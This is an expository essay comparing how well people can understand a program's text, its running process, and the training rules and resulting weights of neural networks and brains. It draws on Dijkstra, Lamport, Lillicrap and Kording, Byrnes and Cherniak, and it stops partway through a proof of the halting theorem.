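# Understanding a program and understanding it as it runs, in computers, brains and neural networks

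## Programs, processes and states

Computer scientists distinguish a program, which is a fixed text, from a process, which is what happens when a machine runs it. A person can know the text thoroughly and still be unable to say what the machine is doing at a given moment. People who study brains or artificial neural networks (the trained systems behind today's language models) face a similar problem, and several writers hold that the rules that build a brain or a network are easier to understand than the states those rules produce. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "program", "state" and above all "understand", because each word has more than one meaning and a writer can switch between them without anybody noticing.

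### One small program

Lamport (2008), in *Computation and State Machines*, takes as an example a program of three labelled lines that multiplies whole numbers. It keeps two numbers, i and f, and f begins at 1. In plain words:

- test: if i is greater than 1, go to mult; otherwise go to done.
- mult: replace f by i × f, lower i by 1, and go to test.
- done: stop.

Suppose somebody sets i to 3 and starts the machine. It passes through six states.

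| Moment | Next line | i | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | mult | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | test | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | mult | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | test | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | done | 1 | 6 |

The three lines are the program. Each row of the table is a state, which is everything one would need to write down at that moment to resume the work later. Here, that is two numbers and a place in the text. The rows in order make up a trace, and the process is the program being carried out over time. If somebody else starts the same program with i at 7, there are two instances of it, each with its own numbers, place in the text and history. The algorithm is the procedure the program follows, which is to multiply together the numbers from the starting value down to 1. It is not tied to any particular language or machine, and a clerk could follow it with a pencil.

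The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* surveys attempts since the 1950s to define "algorithm" and finds no consensus. One definition, from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, requires an algorithm to finish after finitely many steps, leave no step ambiguous and use only operations that a person could do exactly with pencil and paper. Lamport argues that an algorithm is more than a matching of inputs to outputs, because otherwise bubble sort and heap sort, two different ways of putting a list in order, would be the same algorithm.

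Even a three-line program specifies what happens in states that its runs never reach. In Lamport's formal version of the program, if i is −6, f is 11 and the machine is at mult, the next values of i and f are −7 and −66. No run reaches this state, because a machine reaches mult only when i exceeds 1. The program's text determines what follows any state, but finding out which states occur takes further reasoning.

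The usual tool for that reasoning is an invariant, a statement that holds in every state the program can reach. In the table, f multiplied by the factorial of i (i × (i − 1) × … × 1) is 6 in every row: 1 × 6, 3 × 2, 6 × 1. To prove an invariant, one checks that it holds at the start and that no step can break it. The line mult keeps the product the same because it only moves the factor i from the factorial into f, and the line test does so because it changes neither number. When the program stops, i is 1, so f must be the factorial of the starting number. This proof works whether the program starts at 3 or 3 million, and it doesn't require looking at a trace.

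Grouping programs by their text can also give a different result from grouping them by what they do when they run. Lamport compares three short C programs that compute the factorial of 7. One loops upward from 1, one loops downward from 7, and one uses recursion, a procedure that calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers. He reports from experience, without giving a count, that computer scientists usually pick the recursive program as the odd one out because it looks different on the page. But the downward loop is the one that runs differently. It begins with 7 × 1 and 6 × 7, while the other two perform 2 × 1, 3 × 2, 4 × 6 and so on. All three print 5,040 only because the order of the factors doesn't affect the product. Lamport suggests replacing multiplication with subtraction, which makes the downward loop print −2 and the recursive program print 4. The upward loop, as he prints it, gives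 3 because it has an extra first step at 1, which has no effect under multiplication. If the loop starts at 2, it also gives 4.

On a real computer, the record of a state is longer. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, describes a program as "a lifeless thing" that sits on the disk and a process as a running program. The state of a process includes the memory it can use, the files it has open and the registers, which are small stores inside the processor. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. One processor can keep tens or hundreds of processes going because the operating system can stop a process, save its registers, run something else, and later restore the registers so that the process continues where it left off.

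The idea is older than computers. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a person who computes on paper and keeps stopping to do other things. Each time, the person must leave a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper together completely determine the state of the work.

### Dijkstra's letter

Dijkstra (1968), in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, argued against the "go to" instruction, which can send the machine to any other place in the program's text. The computing journal *Communications of the ACM* printed the letter under the title programmers remember, "Go To Statement Considered Harmful". Dijkstra's reasons apply to much more than this one instruction.

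Dijkstra argues that although a programmer's work ends with a correct program, its real subject is the process the machine carries out, because that process has to deliver the result. He adds that people are fairly good at mastering static relations but poor at picturing events that unfold in time. A sensible programmer therefore makes the order of the text correspond as simply as possible to the order of events in time. Dijkstra bases his claim about human abilities on his experience as a programmer and cites no experiment for it.

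To make the correspondence exact, Dijkstra asks what one would have to record, if a process stopped after some arbitrary action, to repeat it up to that point. For a plain list of instructions, a pointer to a place in the text is enough, even if the program has branches of the form "if this, do that". Procedures, which are pieces of text that other parts of the program call, require more. The machine may be inside the same procedure on behalf of different callers, so one needs a list of pointers as long as the current chain of calls. Loops bring the machine back to the same place repeatedly, so one also needs the number of the current repetition for each loop. A list of these pointers and counts then locates any moment in the process. Dijkstra calls these values coordinates and stresses that the programmer doesn't control them, because they come from the write-up of the program and from the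 run.

Coordinates matter because a variable has meaning only relative to the progress of the process. His example is a program that counts the people in an initially empty room by adding 1 to n whenever somebody comes in. n almost always equals the number of people in the room, but between a person's entry and the addition it is one too low, so nobody can interpret n without knowing whether the addition has happened yet. The same is true of the factorial program, where an f of 6 is the final answer in a run from 3 but only the result of the first pass in a run from 6.

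Free use of "go to" ruins the coordinates. If the machine can arrive at a line from anywhere, the place and the loop counts no longer show what has gone before. One can still number the actions from the start, like the ticks of a clock, and every number then picks out exactly one moment. Dijkstra's complaint is that such numbers are of no help: it becomes extremely complicated to define, in ticks, all the moments at which n is one less than the number of people. (Lamport's three lines contain a "go to" of their own, but only to form an ordinary loop, so the count of passes survives.)

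Dijkstra's remedy works for programs because a programmer can write with a reader in mind. Nobody wrote a brain or a trained network that way, so the remedy cannot be used to solve the same difficulty there.

### Where the program ends and the state begins

Dijkstra treats text and process as different things, and for a programmer they are. Inside the machine the boundary between them moves, because one machine's rules can become symbols on another machine's tape. Turing showed how to turn the rules of any of his machines into a row of letters and then into a whole number. His first example, a machine with four rules that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a 47-digit number that begins 31332531. He then described a universal machine, which computes the same sequence as any other machine whose description is at the start of its tape.

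Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946) observed in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that if a computer's instructions are encoded as numbers, and the machine can somehow distinguish an instruction from a number, one memory can hold both. In Lamport's description of such a computer, the state is therefore the contents of the memory and all the registers. A particular program is represented only by a condition on the starting state, which requires that the program's text be in some part of memory and that the program counter be at its first instruction.

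The line between program and state depends on the level at which a machine is described. A video game's programmer calls the code the program, and calls the score, the map and each character's position the state. At the level of the chip, the game's code is also part of the memory's contents, and another game could replace it. The only fixed rules at that level are built into the wiring, which fetches each instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. The discussion under the online essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* similarly describes a reprogrammable chip as a large unchangeable algorithm that finds and runs a smaller one nested inside it. James Moor argued in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the division between hardware and software is likewise a practical one, so that what counts as software for one professional may be hardware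 for another.

Some machines have no separate program. The essay's example is a mechanical adder, which does binary addition through the way its parts fit together. It has an algorithm and states, but asking about its software makes no sense.

We also choose what counts as a single step. Replacing f by i × f can be one step, two (multiply, then store), or three (read i, read f, store the product). Lamport notes that this choice does not affect the output of a program that runs alone. But when several processes share variables, another process may act after i is read and before f is read, and programmers who think of the line as one step make errors that they cannot see in the program's text.

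The distinction between program and state still holds if we specify the level. At any one level, the program is what stays fixed during the run and the state is what changes, so a claim such as "the program is simple and the state is not" can be true of the chip but false of the game.

### Three layers in networks and brains

An artificial neural network consists of many units that each do simple arithmetic. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after an adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. With inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 0.25, a unit passes on 1. If the second weight is changed to −0.5, the sum is −0.5, which the adjustment turns into 0.

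Engineers set a network's weights indirectly, by writing training code. The code specifies an architecture (which units feed which), an objective that measures how bad the outputs are, and a learning rule. A computer starts with arbitrary weights. It then runs the network on examples, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The final weights normally stay fixed while people use the network. Activations are the numbers that the units pass on while the network processes a particular input. An instance of a language model also has a context, which is the text and other input it is processing. Two people using the same model at the same time share its weights but have separate contexts and activations.

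A brain has a rough counterpart to each layer.

| | Neural network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that build it | Training code | Genome and learning rules |
| What the building leaves behind | Weights | Synapses, the connections between neurons |
| What happens from moment to moment | Activations | Neural activity |

The match is loose. Synapses change while the brain is in use, so training and use are not separate stages. The genome is also a poor match for source code. A commenter on *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* grants that DNA is the closest thing a brain has to a program separate from the machine, but argues against reading it as one, because genes do much else and often control how structures grow, which constrains the brain's algorithm without specifying it. The essay's author replies that an eye works by the principles of optics although evolution never wrote them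 down, and that the principles behind the brain's algorithm could likewise fill a textbook one day. The two positions are compatible, since a brain may well run an intelligible algorithm that isn't written down anywhere.

A neural network's weights can be state or program, depending on which process is being described. During training, the training code is the program, each update to the weights is a step, and the finished weights are part of the state in which the process stopped. When the network is in use, the weights are part of the program, because they stay fixed and, together with the architecture, determine which activations follow from a given input. Somebody who claims to understand a language model's program but not its process may therefore mean that they understand the training code but not the training, or that they understand the weights and architecture but not the network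 as it runs.

By Dijkstra's reasoning, the weights should be manageable because they are static. A typical language model also has excellent coordinates, since the layer number and the position in the text locate the moment when any activation arises. But a reader can know where a number arises without knowing what it stands for. In the room-counting program, somebody had decided that n would count people, and the coordinates served only to show when n was accurate. Nobody decided what each weight would stand for. The weights have no variable names and no procedures with a stated purpose, so nobody can read them as they stand. Turing's 47 digits look just as hard to read, but a fixed key turns them back into four rules, and the weights come with no such key.

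*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how theorists have pictured computing, argues that "program" and "algorithm" have the wrong associations for a huge computation that no person wrote or can read and that comes with no guarantee. It also argues that there is no sharp division between an algorithm and its input. A very short program can treat the start of its input as a description of a learning procedure and then run that procedure, however complicated. Training a language model has a similar effect, since a fairly simple procedure turns an enormous amount of data into a very complicated procedure.

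### Five things that understanding can mean

People who say they understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain why it does so, describe it briefly, repair it, or build another. All five are so easy with the factorial program that they look like a single ability, but with larger systems a person can have some of these abilities without the others.

Anyone with a second copy of a program that involves no chance can predict its output by running the copy on the same input, without learning how the program produces it. But prediction can also be a serious test of a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their 1972 work, treated programs as theories of human problem-solving. They used a program's traces to predict the mental steps a person would take on the same problem, compared the predictions with what the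 person reported, and revised the program where the two disagreed. Moor objected that a simulation of this kind is at best a model, and that explaining the phenomena requires a theory.

The invariant explains why the factorial program gives the right answer. Unlike a recorded trace, this explanation also applies to starting values that nobody has tried. But a person who follows the proof perfectly cannot recite the digits of the factorial of 1,000 without doing the multiplications.

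"It computes factorials" briefly describes every run of the program. A system can be described this way only if it is compressible, meaning that most of its detail can be left out without loss for the task at hand. Which detail can be left out depends on the task. For example, the order of the multiplications is irrelevant to the printed answer but crucial to somebody who has put in the minus signs.

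Repairing a system requires further knowledge. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers who modify a program need a theory of it, which is knowledge they need not have written down, and that this theory matters more than the documentation. They also need to know what the system is supposed to do, because a program can contain an error only relative to a specification. A brain has no specification. A neural network has a training objective, but this may differ from what its users want.

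Rebuilding varies the most in how much understanding it requires. Copying a file of weights takes no insight and produces a working duplicate. At the other extreme, *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* claims that a fast enough computer with the right program could in principle replace 99.8% of the neurons in the human central nervous system, all except those that handle physical and chemical input and output. This would require the right program, which the author grants science does not yet know. Engineers who build neural networks fall in between. They can rerun the training code from different arbitrary weights and get a second network of similar ability, with different numbers in it, without being able to explain what any one of those numbers is for.

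## The argument that rules are easier to understand than what they produce

Engineers can teach a student how to train a network that recognizes cats, but nobody can tell the student how the trained network recognizes one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that neuroscientists face much the same situation with brains. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

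1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
2. The rules that build a neural network have a compact description.
3. A trained network that performs as well as people do across many tasks has no compact description, because most of what it contains comes from a complicated world.
4. Brains also acquire much of what they contain by learning from that world.
5. So the rules by which networks and brains develop and learn are easier to understand than the weights, connections and activity that result.

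They call their inference from networks to brains a conjecture and use it to advise neuroscientists on what to study. Other writers have reached similar conclusions with different arguments, and they do not all mean the same thing by "rules" or "understand".

### A hundred lines and millions of weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording point out that engineers have complete access to such a network and can calculate any activation in it, so in one sense they have a full description of it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. They offer no measurement of this feeling, though few engineers at the time would have disagreed.

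The code fits in 100 lines partly because it is written in a high-level language, where a line can call ready-made procedures from a library whose own code is far longer. A reader can follow it because each procedure has a name and a known purpose. Lillicrap and Kording accept that something similar might one day exist for trained networks, an "intermediate language" in which a programmer could write a strong Go player or image recognizer without training it. This is a high standard, since someone could explain a good deal about a network without being able to write one by hand.

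When engineers look inside a network during training, they mostly check the spread of activations to see whether learning has stalled. This helps them fix the training but doesn't explain what the network computes. By 2019, researchers had also tried removing units, drawing the patterns that particular units respond to, and searching for images that fool a network. Lillicrap and Kording judged that year that none of this gave a good understanding of AlexNet (an image classifier), AlphaGo (a Go-playing program) or GPT-2 (a language model). They were writing in the early years of this kind of research, so their judgment is weak evidence about what later methods could find.

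### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

The premise that trained networks have no compact description needs more support than people's failure to find one. Lillicrap and Kording begin with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge at a glance how good a position is. Go has 100^800, or 10^1600, reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options at each. Advice that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10^1599, which is no help. They add that the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to improve. People have long tried to distill the game in manuals, largely without success.

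A large number of possible games is not enough to show that a game is hard to understand. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. With large heaps the number of possible games is enormous, but a short calculation on the heap sizes finds a winning move whenever there is one. The argument therefore depends on the heavy tail, and the evidence for that is the experience of Go players and people who write Go programs.

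A short program could also play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end, though no computer could ever finish the calculation. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The rules of Go, the training code and some random numbers therefore completely determined its weights. The weights are hard to summarize because of the amount of calculation that went into them.

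Knowledge of the everyday world is different, as Lillicrap and Kording illustrate with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle, and it seems unlikely that anyone is born knowing them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, with many facts about each, and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that matches them must therefore store a great deal of information that no formula can replace. Some areas are simpler, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, which Lillicrap and Kording expect scientists to be good at modeling.

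Their direct evidence about networks comes from compression experiments such as distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Networks trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet benchmark did not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording stress that people couldn't understand the shrunken networks either, even though they were smaller by a factor of hundreds. This counts against treating compression and understanding as the same thing.

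### Does a long description rule out understanding?

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has made the link between compression and understanding more precise. On his account, as *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes it, a person understands a subject better if they can generate more information about it from less that they have memorized. Somebody who knows the invariant of the factorial program understands the program well by this standard, because they can say what it will output from any starting number. Somebody who has memorized the training code of an image classifier understands the training well but the finished network poorly, because they can generate very little information about the network. They can say how many layers it has, but not whether it will mistake a particular husky for a wolf.

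*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who holds that compressing data very well requires extracting the "hidden secrets" in it. Training a network to predict text is a way of compressing that text, so on his view the weights are already a compact description of the data. But a machine can use a compact description that a person can't understand, such as a compressed file. The paper asks why some compressions illuminate more than others, and the argument from compactness is incomplete without an answer.

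Incompressible material can also be easy to understand. A telephone directory is hard to compress, since a person's name does not determine their number, but it is easy to use because it is in alphabetical order and each entry makes sense without the others. The facts about balloons are also simple, and a person could read through a long list of them. So the amount of knowledge in a network cannot be the whole reason nobody can read its weights. Another reason is that the knowledge has no visible entries. Lillicrap and Kording describe it as a distributed pattern of changes to the weights, and if one fact is spread over thousands of weights that also store other facts, there may be no short passage to look up. Researchers would have to study the inside of the network, not just measure how much it knows, to find out whether they can separate the facts again.

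Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, replies that more compact descriptions of trained networks seem possible. Convolutional networks, the type engineers long used most for images, apply the same small set of weights at every place in the picture. She cites a finding that as much as 95% of a network's weights could be guessed from the other 5%, and a training method that produces networks that work as well with only a fraction of the weights. These results show that weights contain a lot of redundancy, but 5% of a hundred million weights is still five million unlabeled numbers. At the time, the main thing anyone could say about good weights was that training finds them. Her more promising suggestion is that researchers look for properties that every good set of weights shares.

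Lindsay agrees that one component, the data, is undeniably large. She asks whether vision scientists must include all of ImageNet in their explanation of sight, or whether a summary of its statistics would be enough. If a summary is enough, the world is more compressible than the balloon example suggests, at least for vision.

Many neuroscientists hope for a level of description between the single cell and the whole animal, and often compare it with the physics of gases. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict and control it. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison because the atoms of a gas are identical and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may keep traces that go back to the animal's birth. They accept that a summary that loses detail could help predict eye movements, for example,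 but deny that it could do what the brain does in domains where the environment itself has no short description.

A system can also have a short description when its parts are not interchangeable. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers are therefore enough to specify the state of the whole network, although its neurons need not be alike. The network is linear and noise-driven, and it performs no difficult task, so it does not refute the claim about brains. But it shows that a neuroscientist would have to check a particular circuit before concluding that it has no equivalent of temperature.

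### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes a related argument because he wants to know how soon somebody could build AI on the brain's principles. He gives three reasons why understanding the brain well enough to do that is much easier than understanding the brain itself. First, rules are easier to understand than what they produce. Plenty of people can program and train an image network, but practically nobody could look at a trained network's hundred million weights and explain in full how it tells breeds of dog apart. Second, an algorithm can be much simpler than the physical object that carries it out. The people who train these networks know little about the machine underneath, from the quantum physics of its transistors to the instruction set of its processor. Third, a builder could leave out much of the brain. People who lack a cerebellum or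 a sense of smell can still make plans and live independently, and a builder wouldn't need to copy the circuit that coordinates vomiting.

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes's announcement of a 15-part series of posts, states the conclusion as a loose analogy in which understanding the brain well enough to imitate it is like knowing how to train an image network. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Only the contrast between learning rules and trained networks supports Lillicrap and Kording's argument. The point about transistors is about levels of description, and it applies to trained networks as much as to their training code. The point about the cerebellum is about what the builder wants, and someone who studies nausea would leave out different parts.

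Byrnes made a stronger claim earlier, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and can write ordinary code that does the same thing, even though how the circuit does it may be a hopeless mess. He expects evolution to exploit every side effect of a cell, much as an automated search once produced a chip circuit that relied on electrical quirks. But animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a circuit's usefulness should be explainable by those regularities. One of his examples is a crustacean circuit that produces a rhythm by very complicated means. He says he could produce a rhythm with one line of Python.

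Recognizing a balloon is also useful, and in this case the claim conflicts with the argument from incompressibility. Lillicrap and Kording say it is presumably hopeless to communicate a working model of a behavior like image recognition, because the model would have to include all the peculiar facts the behavior depends on. A rhythm is a poor test of the claim because its useful part can be described in one line. The regularities that help an animal may each be simple, but there may be millions of them.

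Byrnes has a possible reply. In the discussion under his essay, he distinguishes learning algorithms, the content that people learn, and innate behaviors, and says that a builder mainly needs the learning algorithms. He could therefore write readable code for a system that learns to recognize balloons and then let it learn. On this reading, he agrees with Lillicrap and Kording about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. But then the claim no longer covers every useful circuit. If part of an adult's brain has learned to recognize written words, readable code can't do the same job until somebody has trained it, and the trained system would then use a set of weights to do that job.

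They still disagree about instincts. Lillicrap and Kording think scientists may hope to understand what an animal inherits, because the genome limits how much information that can contain. Byrnes is least confident about understanding this inherited part. He can imagine an instinct that helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would keep it, but no simple account would explain what it is for. A learning system may also depend on many inherited details. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution has probably built many highly specific cost functions into the brain, each of which trains part of the cortex on what the animal needs. (A cost function plays the role of the objective in training code.) If so, the brain's equivalent of the training code contains a long list of special cases and is very different from engineers'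 100 lines.

Byrnes's least intuitive claim is that the "key operating principles" of human intelligence will be dramatically easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with about 100 neurons. A commenter objects that Byrnes uses the phrase in two senses, to mean algorithms and data structures for humans but every molecular cause and effect for the worm. Byrnes replies that in both cases he means a description detailed enough to show how the system meets a design specification, but that the two specifications are very different. For humans, the specification is a list of recognizable abilities, such as using language and inventing things. For the worm, it is everything that helps it reproduce, including quirks that matter once in several generations. He agrees that explaining how a worm flees a predator would be far easier than explaining human intelligence, and that a human nervous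 system is much harder to understand than a worm's if one asks the same question about both.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the comparison depend on which questions are asked. Anyone can make a system look easy or hopeless to understand by choosing whether to ask about one ability or about everything it does. For example, researchers may be able to explain how a neural network tells huskies from poodles long before they can explain what it does with every possible picture.

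### A hash table seen from the memory

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of minds and AI, has a thought experiment in which people fail to find an algorithm even though it is compact. An explorer in the ruins of an alien civilization finds a working computer, can watch its memory change, and wants to work out what algorithm it is running. In a concrete version, the computer's program uses a hash table, and the investigator has never heard of hash tables. The investigator gets noisy, intermittent readings from a changing set of memory locations.

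A hash table stores things so that a program can find them quickly. Suppose a program stores phone numbers in ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. It adds up the alphabet positions of the letters in a name and uses the last digit of the total as the slot number. "Cat" gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, so Cat's number goes in slot 4. To look it up later, the program repeats the sum and goes straight to slot 4. "Ann" gives 29 and "Bob" gives 19, so both belong in slot 9. Whichever is stored second goes in the next free slot, which is slot 0 if the program returns to the start after slot 9.

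Someone who knows how a hash table works can explain it in a minute, but in memory the table looks like a jumble. If Ann is added before Bob, she is in slot 9 and he is in slot 0. If he is added first, they change places, although the program is storing the same information. The table can occupy a different region of memory each time the program starts, and many real programs also mix a new random number into the calculation at each start, so the same names end up in different slots. An investigator who compares recordings of the memory may find correlations, and an automated search might even produce a program that predicts the next reading, but neither result would require anyone to have the idea of a hash table. Benson-Tilsen thinks a person who had the idea could build a hash table without the recordings, use it for another purpose and explain it in a few paragraphs.

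His advice is to stop staring at the memory for a while and try to make a computer do something difficult. For example, a programmer might need to apply a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates. They will want a quick way to check whether an item has come up before, and may well reinvent the hash table. But he points out that the programmer could instead leave the work to an automated search, which might find a program that uses hash tables internally. The programmer would then have a solution without having learned the idea behind it. Engineers who train networks are in much the same position.

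The thought experiment supports the claim that a program can be simpler than the record of its run. It also weakens one kind of evidence for Lillicrap and Kording's argument. If intelligent people can study a computer's memory and miss something as simple as a hash table, their failure to find a compact description of a trained network is poor evidence that there isn't one. Benson-Tilsen grants that an expert on hashing might recover some of what the computer is doing, so the investigator's main handicap is not knowing about hashing. The investigator could learn about it in an afternoon, but no such lesson would reduce the number of facts about balloons.

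### Two distinctions in one argument

The hash table and the balloons show two different difficulties. The hash table depends on the distinction between program and process, and the balloons depend on Lillicrap and Kording's distinction between the rules that build a system and what those rules produce. A network's weights show that these distinctions are separate, because the weights are fixed, like the text of a program, but are also a product of training. The distinctions are easy to confuse because training code is both a fixed text and a set of rules, while the activity of a brain is both a running process and a product.

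| | As a fixed text | As it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that build | Training code | The training run |
| What they produce | Weights | Activations on a particular input |

A network's weights are as static as its training code, so Dijkstra's worry about processes cannot explain why engineers find the weights so much harder to read. Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the weights contain a great deal of detail from the world. A process can also be baffling without such detail. Byrnes mentions the busy beaver problem, which involves tiny programs, some of which nobody had been able to prove would ever stop.

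We can therefore learn little about one difficulty from evidence about the other. Someone who learned to read weights would have solved the problem of the product but not the problem of the process, because two instances with the same weights can do quite different things when their contexts differ. Nor would following every step of a training run be enough to know what the resulting weights stand for.

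### Cherniak's doubt about the mind's program

The argument assumes that the rules are tractable. Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, had questioned a similar assumption three decades earlier. In the 1980s, many researchers thought that a wiring diagram of the brain would be useless to them but that a description of the mind as a program would be manageable. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak argued that the program would be unmanageable too.

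Cherniak first estimated its size. An adult might have 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 entries of general knowledge and 100,000 goals. For personal memories, he assumed that a person learns something new every minute of a 70-year life, sleeps dreamlessly for a third of it and forgets nine-tenths of the rest, which leaves over two million. Another 600,000 patterns for seeing, hearing and moving bring the total to about three million items. He considered the result at least 100 times larger than the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield, which was estimated at up to 10 million lines. Experts doubted that anyone could make even that software reliable. Studies he cites found about one error per 100 statements in properly tested programs, and the computer scientist David Parnas had seen full proofs of correctness only for programs well under 500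 lines.

Cherniak says these are back-of-the-envelope figures, and his conclusion relies more on the program's structure. He expects the parts of a mind's program to be so interconnected that an error in one place spreads to others. He also expects the program to take shortcuts, because exact reasoning would take too long. Checking whether 140 independent beliefs are consistent by going through every combination of true and false would take 2^140 steps. A computer that took one step in the time light needs to cross a proton could not have finished even if it had started at the Big Bang. Minds must therefore use methods that are fast and sometimes wrong. Nobody can prove such a program correct, and it is hard even to define an acceptable error rate, because that depends on which situations matter to people.

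Much of the conflict with Lillicrap and Kording comes from the word "program". Cherniak deliberately makes no distinction between procedures and stored data, so his program includes everything a person has learned. In a network, most of that would be in the weights. He also says that the genetic blueprint for the brain is orders of magnitude smaller than the program of the mind. All three would then agree that the inherited description is much shorter than a description of the finished mind.

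Part of the disagreement remains after this translation. Cherniak suspects that the mind's procedures are themselves a "kludge", a patchwork of special-purpose tricks, since evolution does not select for methods that theorists find elegant. If this is true of the way people learn, and not only of what they have learned, then the second premise holds for artificial networks but not for brains. Byrnes expects the opposite, that the neocortex runs a uniform, readable learning algorithm. Cherniak allows for two milder outcomes. He thinks people could grasp some of the mind's overall plan and its smaller separable parts, and that a simpler program, unlike the human one, might produce the same range of intelligent behavior. Such a program would be very useful to engineers but would not help neuroscientists understand the brain.

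He also sets a higher standard for understanding, because he wants to establish that the program is correct, as an engineer would before trusting it with a missile shield. Lillicrap and Kording mostly want to build and improve systems, and a recipe may be enough for that even if nobody can verify the result.

### What the recipe leaves out

An engineer can know a network's training code by heart without knowing what the network has learned. If one company trains an image network on dogs and another runs the same code on chest X-rays, the two networks will do different things, and the code won't explain the difference. Nobody can look through a million photographs and predict which features a network will rely on, so having the data isn't enough either. To find out whether the X-ray network responds to tumors or to the label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images, someone has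 to examine the network itself.

Lillicrap and Kording partly accept this. They divide an explanation into compact principles and data that cannot be compressed, and claim to understand only how the principles turn the data into a working system. They still consider this the more valuable half. Trained weights are of little use outside the task the network already performs, while somebody who knows the learning rule, architecture and objective can change these and predict roughly how the results will change. This is a good answer for people who design new networks, but it does not help a hospital that has bought one decide whether to trust it.

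For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works, the field's usual question. They recommend that researchers who map connections concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and worry less about which neuron connects to which, and that those who switch cells on and off with light target the signals that guide learning. *The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophical paper on what deep learning implies about minds, similarly sets aside whether brains contain anything like a particular type of network and considers the general structure of learning. Lillicrap and Kording still allow that brains may be more modular, more nearly linear or noisier than artificial networks in ways that make them easier to understand, and that researchers may one day understand a network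 trained on ImageNet.

This advice is hard for neuroscientists to follow. Engineers have the training code because they wrote it, but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's learning rules from synapses and neural activity, which are hard to understand according to the argument itself. They can instead guess a rule, train a network with it, and compare the network's activations with recordings from an animal, without having to decode either. Lindsay reviews many such comparisons. Networks trained to recognize objects predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system better than any earlier model did, and networks that are better at the task tend to make better predictions. But most researchers trained their networks with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error. Many consider this method biologically implausible. One of the first studies to find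 the match, published in 2014, used a different training procedure. If different learning rules lead to similar activity, neuroscientists cannot use the match to determine which rule the brain uses.

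## What mathematics proves about predicting a program from its text

The investigator who couldn't find the hash table lacked an idea that could have been taught in an afternoon. For some questions about programs, though, mathematicians have proved that no idea will ever be enough to answer them for every program. These theorems don't imply that nobody can know what a particular complicated program will do.

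### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

The factorial program stops. If a programmer changes "lower i by 1" to "raise i by 1" and starts it at 3, it runs forever. Somebody who watches a program for a day and sees it still running has learned nothing certain, because it might stop tomorrow. A halting checker would remove the doubt. It would take the text of any program, together with an input, and always print a correct verdict of "stops" or "runs forever". A proof that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper shows that nobody can write one:

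1. Suppose somebody has written a halting checker.
2. Use it to build a program called Twist. Twist takes a program's text and runs the checker on that program, with the same text as its input.
3. If the verdict is "stops", Twist goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", Twist stops.
4. Run Twist on its own text. The checker has to give a verdict on exactly this run.
5. If the verdict is "stops", Twist loops forever. If it is "runs forever", Twist stops. The verdict is wrong either way, so the supposed checker doesn't work.

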